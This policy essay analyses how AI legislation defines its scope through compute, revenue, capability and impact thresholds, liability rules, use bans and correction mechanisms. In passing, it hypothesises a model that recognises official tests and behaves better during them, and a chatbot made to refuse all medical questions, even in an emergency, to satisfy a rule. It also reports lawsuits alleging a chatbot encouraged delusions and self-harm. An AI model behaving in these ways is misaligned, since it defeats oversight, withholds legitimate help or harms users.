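- **Cost-level** thresholds measure what went into a model, such as training compute or money.
- **Model-level** thresholds measure the finished model, for example by how well it finds software vulnerabilities.
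- **Impact-level** thresholds measure the model's reach. The EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

The report advises lawmakers to start with the kind of trigger that matches their aim, then check when a company can know the number, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on all three, but the report objects that company size is a poor guide to who builds influential or risky models. It cites DeepSeek as a small company with a hugely influential model, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as relatively small by conventional measures such as headcount. A size threshold could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

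These are good arguments against counting employees, but they are weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI and would leave out most of a retailer's or bank's budget. The report warns specifically against "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works. However, a spending trigger doesn't solve the DeepSeek problem if a company can build a powerful model cheaply.

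In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commented for the Institute for Law & AI on an earlier draft. They agreed that compute, combined with other measures, is preferable to a developer-level threshold, because the special problems of foundation models come from the models and not their creators, "who vary considerably". They suggested also judging any proxy by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and how well it keeps up with change. Revenue is clear and fairly hard to evade, but it tracks risk badly.

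They would instead use company size to exempt small businesses or give them lighter duties, once another trigger has identified the models that matter. SB 53 does roughly this, with compute as the proxy for danger and revenue as the proxy for being able to afford the precautions. The legislature said that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the law's yearly review must consider whether the definition of a large developer still picks out "well-resourced" ones.

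### A small lab, a supermarket and an open model

A hypothetical company with 60 employees and $10 million in yearly revenue trains one of the world's best models. It spends $400 million of its investors' money a year, including $150 million on computing for this model, whose training takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California and New York would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to report a disaster but not publish a plan to prevent one. It spends too little to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger. Over three years it would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test but not its revenue test. The only one of the four size tests in the table above that would cover it is the one New York abandoned.

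If better methods let the company train the same model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even the lighter state duties would no longer apply to it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

Suppose a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue trains a modest chatbot to answer customers' questions. A trigger based on revenue alone would cover it, which would be absurd. SB 53 doesn't cover it if training takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By the 2030s, however, ordinary chatbots may exceed that threshold. The supermarket would then have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, while a start-up with an identical model would only have to meet the basic duties. Since the two models are equally dangerous, the only reason for the difference is that the supermarket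 can more easily afford to comply.

Revenue is a rough guide even to whether a company can afford to comply. If compliance costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line and half the revenue of the 60-person lab. But the lab could afford it, because it has $400 million a year to spend. Another developer might have $600 million in revenue and lose $2 billion a year, while a third has $450 million in revenue and a healthy profit. SB 53 gives the heavier duties to the developer that is losing money. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching a product, which is a reason to look at a company's funding as well as its sales. The paper also mentions letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions.

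When a developer lets anyone download its model, its revenue may not reflect how widely the model is used, because other companies can run the model and keep what they earn from it. A developer could have $100 million in revenue and a model that thousands of businesses depend on. An impact-level threshold would suit this case better in principle, but the California Report notes that developers of open models may not know how many people use their models. Companies that only run the model have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, however large they are, because they didn't train it.

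A developer that meets the revenue test has to publish its framework and report incidents, but it may never hear about an incident on someone else's computers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the agreement under which Governor Hochul signed the Act lets the developer explain the limits of what it knows in its report when an unaffiliated company has modified the model.

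The comparison with banks also fits open models poorly. A bank can make its existing accounts safer by changing its procedures, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The most useful checks are therefore the ones the developer makes on that particular model before releasing it.

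## Rules that name the conduct or the harm

A direct rule needs no measure of the model or the company behind it. A legislature can make developers pay when their AI injures someone, or ban a harmful use of AI, without mentioning training compute, test scores or revenue. But someone still has to prove the injury or the use. And because the penalty usually comes afterwards, it changes what developers do only if they expect it to be likely and large.

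### Paying for harm after it happens

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety regulation before it. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often requires less knowledge from officials and costs less to run than regulation. Companies usually understand their own activities better than officials do. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it however careful they were, so the court only has to find out who caused it and how large it was. Lawsuits also cost nothing until there is an accident, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. Negligence law has less of this advantage, because the court must also decide what a careful developer would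 have done.

The ability to pay is a bigger problem for AI. In the earlier example of 100 models, a dangerous model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and precautions cost $3 million. If the precautions remove the risk completely, they prevent an expected $50 million of harm, so they are well worth taking. But a laboratory with $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so spending the $3 million saves it only $200,000 in expected damages. The threat of a lawsuit makes the precautions worth the money only for a company with more than $3 billion to lose. If victims have just a 50% chance of tracing the harm to the right model and winning, that threshold rises to $6 billion.

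Liability therefore works best on the richest developers and worst on small laboratories, which laws with a revenue threshold also treat lightly. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers can see what precautions a developer takes and charge careless developers more. If they can't, insurance makes the problem worse, because a developer then loses little by being careless.

Shavell broadly approves of the existing division of labor, in which liability deals with typical accidents and regulation constrains serious hazards to health and the environment. By that reasoning, courts can handle cases where a chatbot gives bad tax return advice, but a legislature shouldn't rely on them to prevent a pandemic.

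### Whether anyone can measure the result

A government that regulates in advance can still aim at the harm itself if officials can measure it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three points at which a rule can intervene. For a factory that pollutes a river, the government can require a plan for reducing pollution, prescribe a particular filter, or limit what comes out of the pipe. The limit is the closest of these to a direct rule. Which approach works best depends mainly on how expensive the results are to measure and how much the regulated companies differ:

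| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Limit the results or prescribe a technology | Limit the results |
| **Results expensive to measure** | Prescribe a technology | Require planning |

Meat safety rules are one of their examples of required planning. American inspectors used to check carcasses by look and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has also required meat and poultry processors to identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and keep records showing that they stay within it.

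In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favor this management-based approach for AI and consider fixed barriers unrealistic. California's SB 53 already takes this approach by requiring risk frameworks from large developers. But AI belongs in more than one corner of the table, because some of its results are visible to anyone, such as a fake nude photograph, and others are not, such as a model's contribution to the chance of a pandemic.

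A legislature that imposes a duty to plan must also decide who has to plan, and the older laws used a proxy to do this. After a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, Congress told the Labor Department to write management rules for companies that use more than a specified amount of certain dangerous chemicals. Massachusetts likewise requires plans for reducing toxic chemicals only from companies that use large quantities of them. These quantities serve the same function as compute thresholds, but they don't go out of date the way compute thresholds can, because a tonne of chlorine is as dangerous now as it was in 1990.

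Companies may also write a plan and ignore it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company that has finished planning compares the cost of carrying out the plan with the penalty it expects for not doing so. If a precaution in the plan costs $3 million and brings the company no benefit, a single fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, won't make the precaution worth taking, even if the company is certain to be fined. Massachusetts relies on companies to discover savings while planning and doesn't require them to carry out their plans.

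Limits on results have their own weaknesses, which Coglianese describes in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with cars that recognised the official laboratory test and ran more cleanly during it. The law limited pollution, but officials measured it in a test, so enforcement depended on a proxy that the law's wording didn't mention. A rule against dangerous AI behaviour would have the same weakness if officials enforced it using tests that the model could recognise.

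A limit on one harm can also be so narrow that it causes another. The first American rules on child-resistant medicine bottles required only that children couldn't open them. Many adults couldn't either, and some who finally managed left them open, which made poisoning more likely. A developer could similarly comply with a rule against harmful medical advice by making its chatbot refuse every medical question, including one from someone having a heart attack.

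### How courts added proxies to the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is a direct rule, but courts have had to do a lot to interpret it. Read literally, it bans every agreement in restraint of trade, and almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a baker who promises all of tomorrow's bread to one café can't sell it to another. In *Standard Oil* (1911), the Supreme Court therefore held that the Act bans only unreasonable restraints.

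A court decides whether a restraint is unreasonable by examining the market, the companies' power in it, and the agreement's likely effect on competition. This "rule of reason" fits the Act's purpose well but can take years of litigation and opposing teams of economists, so the courts developed shortcuts for the worst agreements. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court confirmed that price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se, so defendants can't escape liability by showing that their prices were reasonable. The prosecutor has to prove that they made the agreement, but not that it damaged competition.

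A per se rule is a regulatory proxy that judges wrote. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court acknowledged that such rules invalidate some agreements that a full inquiry might have shown to be reasonable, and accepted this for the sake of certainty and cheaper trials.

Judges can also narrow or abandon these proxies. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), composers had pooled their songs and sold a license for all of them at one price. This was literally price-fixing, but the Court refused to condemn it automatically, because a broadcaster could hardly negotiate with thousands of composers. Correction can be slow, though. In 1911 the Court held that a manufacturer setting its retailers' minimum prices was illegal per se, and it only overruled that decision in 2007.

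The Sherman Act of 1890 has covered software without being amended, but courts have not always applied the per se rule to it. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and tenants accused it of helping competing landlords to keep rents high. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main case proceed but applied the rule of reason, so the tenants would have to prove harm to competition. They would not have needed that proof against landlords who agreed on rents directly.

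A direct rule for AI could develop in the same way if it produced enough cases. Antitrust law encourages lawsuits by awarding successful private plaintiffs three times their losses plus legal fees. It also deals with harm that usually builds up slowly and that money can repair. Judges shouldn't have to learn from experience which AI practices cause catastrophes, because the catastrophes would have to happen first.

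### A ban on one use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems, such as "nudification" apps, that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers material showing child sexual abuse.

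Neither prohibition has a compute threshold, and existing thresholds would have been useless. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely copied image generator from 2022, took roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP to train. That is 1/200 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and half the amount the Commission looks for in a general-purpose model.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's conditions, which differ for providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make the banned material. If the system has a different purpose, the provider still breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making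 such material.

An app's intended purpose is easy to prove when the app advertises that it can undress people in photographs. Officials can read the advertisement and look at the app's buttons without knowing anything about the model. Consent is not much of an obstacle either, because an app that accepts any uploaded photograph has no means of checking whether the person in it agreed.

The condition on foreseeable outcomes is much harder to apply to a general image generator. Suppose its filter stops 99.9% of attempts to make a banned image. If each attempt is independent, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. It is debatable whether that outcome is "reproducible", or whether such a filter can "reliably prevent" it, as the law requires. Officials could settle the matter by naming an acceptable failure rate, but that rate would be a new proxy. The Commission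 is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

Companies will probably adopt proxies of their own. A general image service can't check consent for each picture, so the safest policy is to block all realistic nudity, which also blocks pictures of consenting adults. To avoid covering too much, the law excludes changes that leave a person no more exposed than before, so an app can brighten somebody's beach photographs.

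Models that anyone can download are harder to fit into this scheme. A provider must have safeguards to correct misuse that it observes or that others report, but it can't change copies on other people's computers. Users often adapt these models with small add-on files that other users share, and the law doesn't specify whether installing one is a significant modification. If it is, the provider of the original model may have a defense, and officials have to find whoever made the add-on.

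The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate doesn't break this ban, though the app's provider may. Criminal law has to deal with the pupil, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states to make publishing such images a crime by June 2027.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €700 million, and a small app maker with €2 million up to €140,000. Such fines may not deter an anonymous developer outside the EU, who has little to lose and whom officials may never find. Even so, the conduct is so specific that a legislature gains almost nothing by using a proxy for the whole system, although cases about safeguards are hard.

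### Deception and intent

Laws that predate modern AI can also act as direct rules. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. As of early December, the allegations were unproved.

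States typically bring claims like these under consumer-protection laws, which ban deceptive business practices in general terms. How much compute OpenAI used is irrelevant to such a claim. The state has to compare what the company told customers with what was true, and in many states it doesn't have to show that any particular customer relied on the claim. That is usually easier than proving that a chatbot caused someone's death, as families must in many private suits. An attorney general can also act when the victims are too many, too young or too slightly harmed to sue for themselves, which removes one of Shavell's objections to relying on lawsuits.

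A ban on deception covers only what a company says or conceals, so it doesn't apply to a developer that releases a dangerous model with an honest warning. Many consumer laws also ban "unfair" practices. That ban might cover the developer, but "unfair" is a vaguer term than "deceptive".

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which replaced the much broader bill HB 1709 and has been in force since 1 January 2026, bases its prohibitions on intent. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal outcomes for different groups are not enough by themselves to prove intent to discriminate.

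A rule based on intent gives developers good notice, because they know what they intend. The rule is much less useful to the state, which has to infer intent from documents, product designs and the way a company sells its system. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and outputs, but must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

A rule that requires intent also leaves out carelessness. If a company builds a chatbot to keep users talking and the chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, the company breaks the Texas ban only if it intended that result. The Texas rule on sexual deepfakes is narrower still, because it covers only systems that someone develops or distributes with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful material. An app that generates fake nude images of people but also lets users try on clothes virtually might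 escape the Texas rule, but the EU's test of foreseeable outcomes would probably cover it.

The Texas law is well suited to punishing malicious developers without worrying the others, but it covers far too little to protect against AI accidents, since hardly any developer intends one. Dropping the numerical threshold doesn't by itself make a rule target the danger more closely.

### A liability bill with a compute threshold

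The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would let people sue over a defective frontier model much as they can sue over a defective car. Harm would trigger liability, but the bill still has to define whose models it covers.

It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The number is in square brackets, so each state could choose its own. The definition of a frontier model includes no compute test. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and must be capable of causing death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated without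 meaningful human control.

The compute threshold may therefore matter less than it seems. A company that trained a huge weather model would count as a frontier developer, but its model does only one task, so the bill wouldn't make the company liable for it. The threshold could matter for a company that trained a model and then sold it, since it carried out the training run but no longer controls the model.

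The capability test probably covers far more than frontier models. Many small chatbots can discuss medicine and make plans, and any of them might cause severe psychological harm. Covering too many models costs developers less under a liability law than under a licensing law, because they pay damages only if their model is defective and hurts someone. But the bill also requires every covered developer to keep records of tests, incidents and model behaviour for at least six years, which would be a noticeable burden for a small company.

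Those records are meant to help victims, who otherwise have little chance of proving what happened inside a developer. If the developer can't produce them, the court may assume they would have counted against the developer. A developer that blames someone else for altering its model must prove that the alteration caused the harm, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count as an alteration. Victims can also recover the whole loss from any company that shares responsibility for it, which helps when another is bankrupt.

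The bill leaves the court to decide whether a model was defective. The court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer protected it against theft and misuse, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. Following standard industry practice wouldn't be a complete defense. These factors are sensible, but they give developers little notice of what the law requires. Two juries could disagree about whether the same 500 hours of safety testing was enough.

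### Employers who decided for themselves

Frazier and Reddie recommend regulating the context in which people use AI. They compare experienced drivers taking large pickup trucks through a city at 10 miles per hour with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous, and the same speed limit applies to both. But rules on AI use would often be harder to enforce than a speed limit, because many uses take place where no official can see them.

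New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must get an independent audit of the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies regardless of the tool's size or how much computing went into it.

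The city's definition of the key phrase covers an employer that relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and the CV 30% therefore needs an audit. It would no longer need one if it changed the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the CV. The definition is fairly precise, but only the employer knows the weights, and many employers have never written any down.

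In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Metcalf, Matias and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about automated tools, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The study can't show how many of the others broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools didn't substantially assist anyone. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from a disobedient one.

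An employer in a borderline case also has a good reason to decide that it is exempt. Fines start at $500, while a published audit that shows bias could help rejected candidates win a discrimination suit.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the city was doing little to check these decisions. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Candidates rarely know that software has scored them, so they are unlikely to complain. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

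Laws can still regulate uses. New York's trigger failed because only employers could see whether the law covered them, and they had the most to gain from staying outside it. The law could have used employer size as a proxy, requiring every large employer to declare whether it used such tools, with a penalty for lying. Inspectors would then at least have had a list to check.

### What replaced credit ratings

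Lawmakers have at least once ordered regulators to remove a proxy from a whole body of law. For decades, American financial rules used credit ratings to decide which bonds were safe. Rating agencies earn most of their fees from the companies that sell the bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace the ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness.

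The agencies substituted several different things:

| Rule | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may buy | An investment-grade rating | The bank judges that the risk of default is low and expects full, timely repayment |
| What money market funds may hold | A high short-term rating | The fund judges that the credit risk is minimal |
| Who may sell bonds using a shorter registration form | An investment-grade rating | Mainly the amount sold, such as $1 billion in three years |
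| How much capital banks need for securities made from pools of loans | Often the rating | A formula |

The tests for banks and funds come closest to a direct rule. They name the danger and leave the institution to assess it, subject to inspection. But banks may still consult ratings as part of their research, and a small bank without its own analysts has good reason to start with them. The test for the registration form replaces one proxy with another, and the amount a company has sold is an even weaker indicator than a rating of whether it will repay.

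The formula for pools of loans also uses proxies, but officials can check them. It begins with the capital that the whole pool needs:

**K = (1 − *W*) × *G* + 0.5 × *W***

*G* is the capital that banks would need if they held the loans directly, and *W* is the share of loans in default or seriously overdue. If *G* is 8% and every borrower is paying, *K* is 8%. If *W* rises to 10%, *K* rises to 0.9 × 8% + 5% = 12.2%. A further calculation divides *K* between the safer and riskier slices of the pool. The result responds to missed payments even if rating agencies haven't changed their ratings, but it does not reflect other differences, such as whether the borrowers still paying have secure jobs.

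American insurers provide a separate test, because the states regulate them and Dodd-Frank's order didn't apply to them. In 2009, state regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for insurers' mortgage securities. Instead, they hired outside firms, PIMCO and later BlackRock, to estimate the losses on each security. This looks like an improvement, since the regulators chose the firms and the firms estimated losses directly.

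Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that the capital requirement for these securities had fallen to about $3.7 billion by 2012, when it would have been $19.4 billion under the old rules. It fell mainly because the new rule based capital on the further losses an insurer expected. Suppose an insurer owns a bond with a face value of $100, expects to get $70 back, and has already written it down to $68 in its accounts. It expects no further loss, so it needs almost no capital. But capital is meant to absorb unexpected losses, and the bond might repay only $50.

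In *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2022), Becker, Opp and Saidi compared mortgage securities with insurers' other bonds, whose capital requirements still depended on ratings. After the reform, insurers became much more likely to keep a downgraded mortgage security than another downgraded bond, and the difference was greater among insurers short of capital. The comparison helps rule out general changes in the market as the cause, but it can't separate the effect of the new measure of risk from the effect of the lower capital requirement that came with it.

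A legislature that replaced a compute threshold with a capability test could make the same mistake by setting the passing score to suit the models already on sale. The law could then be weaker, even if the test measured danger better than compute does.

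## Keeping a proxy but making it correctable

A legislature that keeps a proxy can give officials the power to correct it when it no longer identifies the right models. Officials could exempt a harmless model above the threshold, add a dangerous one below it, or move the threshold. European Union law gives the European Commission all three powers. An American agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and using them can take years.

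### How the EU corrects its threshold

Suppose a developer plans a chatbot that will take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, slightly above the EU's threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. In the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds that the argument is not well enough supported, it rejects the argument and the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

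The developer has to make the case, which is sensible because it has most of the evidence. But the notification may be due before the model exists, in which case the developer can offer only a forecast, perhaps based on smaller versions' test scores. Arguing that the model will be mediocre will probably work better than arguing that its safeguards are careful, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

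Now suppose another developer distils a model that matches the best in the world, using only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The presumption doesn't apply, and the developer has no duty to tell anyone. The Commission can still designate the model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include another proxy. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new, detailed and objective reasons.

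The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by adopting a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't need the full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

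The Commission has left the threshold at 10²⁵, perhaps because raising it would serve some of the Act's aims and lowering it would serve others. Designating individual models avoids this conflict, but someone has to notice a model first. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk category, but the list doesn't include what their developers argued in private.

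### Purpose clauses and reviews

A purpose clause is a passage in a statute that states what the statute is for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites a 2019 American nuclear energy law whose stated purposes include a program to develop the expertise and procedures for licensing advanced reactors. A clause can also require courts to read every other provision in the way that best serves the statute's purpose. Even judges who normally stick to the literal text then have to consider the purpose, because the text requires it.

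A purpose clause could settle some of the disputes about which computation counts. California's SB 53 doesn't specify whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts toward 10²⁶ operations. A court that knew the threshold was meant to identify dangerous models might decide to count it. But a purpose clause wouldn't help with a model that is clearly below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The paper finds little empirical evidence for or against these clauses, though courts have relied on them in several important decisions. Perhaps the best argument for them is that they take almost no effort to write.

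Scheduled reviews are meant to reveal when a proxy has stopped working. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. If it finds that the threshold is too high, developers below the threshold stay exempt until the legislature passes a bill.

Compulsory reviews have a poor record in the United States. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that agencies often treat them as a formality. The reports that accompanied increases in the computer export limit were not much better. But reviews often work well in other countries, and both the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, continue to recommend them.

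The legislature could make it harder for the department to give a boilerplate answer by asking a narrow question. It could require the department to name every model it knows of below the threshold that performs as well as the weakest model above it. A long list would show that the threshold was missing capable models. If the department listed none, outsiders could at least check that claim.

### Expiry dates

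A review can only suggest changing a threshold, but an expiry date forces a decision. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 set its compute thresholds only until 1 January 2027. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the state's Government Operations Agency was to set new ones from then on. But if the agency didn't act in time, the old thresholds would stay in force until it did.

That fallback would have prevented a period in which the law covered nobody, but it would also have removed most of the pressure on the agency. Without a fallback, the agency is under more pressure, but there is a greater risk that the law will cover nobody. The federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress didn't renew it. Nobody had to show that the ban had failed, or that its much-criticised definition of an assault weapon was wrong. An expiry date on an AI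 law would likewise give opponents a chance to end the whole law by doing nothing.

SB 1047 also made only part of its definition adjustable. The agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the condition that training cost more than $100 million, and a model had to meet both to be covered. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁴ operations, a dangerous model that cost $20 million would have stayed exempt. When a definition joins two conditions with "and", officials need to be able to change both.

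### Several triggers at once

A law with a second trigger may not need correcting so soon. Return to the hypothetical market of 100 models, where compute wrongly covers 12 of the 90 safe models and misses 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. Suppose a quick test of biological knowledge also costs $50,000 per model, wrongly flags 9 safe models and misses 3 dangerous ones. If the two triggers make their mistakes independently, the average results are:

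| Trigger | Safe models covered | Dangerous models missed | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 12 | 2 | 141 |
| Compute or the test | 19.8 | 0.6 | 99 |
| Compute and the test | 1.2 | 4.4 | 234 |

Covering a model that meets either trigger is by far the cheapest option, because a missed model costs much more than a false alarm. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two triggers err independently. If the test also misses both of the models that the compute threshold misses, the second trigger adds only false alarms and checking costs, and the total cost rises to $169 million.

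The best second trigger is one that fails for different reasons than the first, even if it is fairly crude. A parameter count adds little to a training-compute threshold because a small distilled model falls below both. The number of users is a weak sign of danger but a better second trigger, because a model trained with little compute will still cross that threshold if it becomes popular.

### Lists of what officials already understand

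Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list is legally "new". A company must notify the agency before making a new chemical, and since 2016 the agency has had to reach a finding about the chemical's risk before production can start.

*Legal Considerations* suggests that a definition of "frontier model" could work in a similar way, by separating models that regulators understand from those they don't. A model would leave the category once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. The category would change as the technology did, and nobody would have to keep guessing the right number of operations. One reason to regulate frontier models is that nobody can predict what they will do, and this definition reflects that reason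 more closely than a compute threshold does.

Substances on the chemicals list could count as "understood" without any finding that they were safe. When the EPA first compiled the list, it included about 62,000 substances because companies were already making them. Asbestos was one of them. The agency tried to ban most uses of it in 1989, lost in court two years later, and finalised a ban on the type still in use only in 2024. An AI law that started with a list of every model already on the market could repeat the mistake by counting those models as understood before anyone had found them safe.

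Models also change more than chemicals do. A listed chemical is the same substance ten years later, but someone may have fine-tuned a listed model or connected it to new tools. Officials would also still need a way to decide which unfamiliar models to examine first. *Legal Considerations* acknowledges that this probably requires either a proxy for unknown abilities or a regulator with the power to sort models one by one.

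### Why American agencies are slow

An American agency normally changes a rule through "notice and comment", a procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes its proposal, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. If the rule has large economic effects, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews it, which typically adds several months.

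Suppose an agency takes 18 months to lower a compute threshold that is meant to track a fixed ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, in that time. A threshold that was exactly right when proposed would be about five times too high when it took effect. The agency could propose a lower number to allow for the delay, but it would have to guess the rate. The estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so over 18 months the compute needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to about 350.

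Agencies can also act faster. An agency can skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did when it skipped the waiting period to close the A800 loophole in 2023. It can issue an "interim final rule" that takes effect at once and complete the procedure later. It can publish guidance, which is quick but not binding. Congress can also set a deadline or exempt a particular rule from comment or White House review. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that many of these shortcuts are limited in scope, and that an agency that uses them too ambitiously risks a lawsuit.

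Updating a threshold quickly isn't enough if officials can't also change what it measures. The United States kept raising its export limit for computers for years after clusters of cheap machines had made the measure obsolete.

### The small electric motor

An agency also needs clear authority to change a definition, as a dispute about motors shows. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act requires the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The Act defines the phrase, but not in enough detail to settle every case. In 2010 the department issued its own definition, which covered motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that motors of more than 1 horsepower weren't small.

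The court upheld the department's definition in 2011. It relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The court found that the Act was ambiguous about motors between 1 and 3 horsepower and that the department's reading was reasonable, so it didn't have to decide whether that reading was the best one.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. The Act tells the department to set standards for small electric motors, but doesn't expressly authorise it to define those motors. If the manufacturers sued today and the court found no implied authority either, it would compare the two definitions and choose the one closer to the statute. The manufacturers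 would have a better chance than they did in 2011.

"Frontier model" is at least as open to dispute as "small electric motor". Suppose a federal law copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047 and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. An agency might calculate that by 2028 this meant 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and publish that number so that developers knew whether the law covered them. If the statute hadn't expressly authorised the agency to do so, a developer just above the number could ask a court to strike it down. *Legal Considerations* adds that agencies may regulate more timidly simply because they expect such lawsuits.

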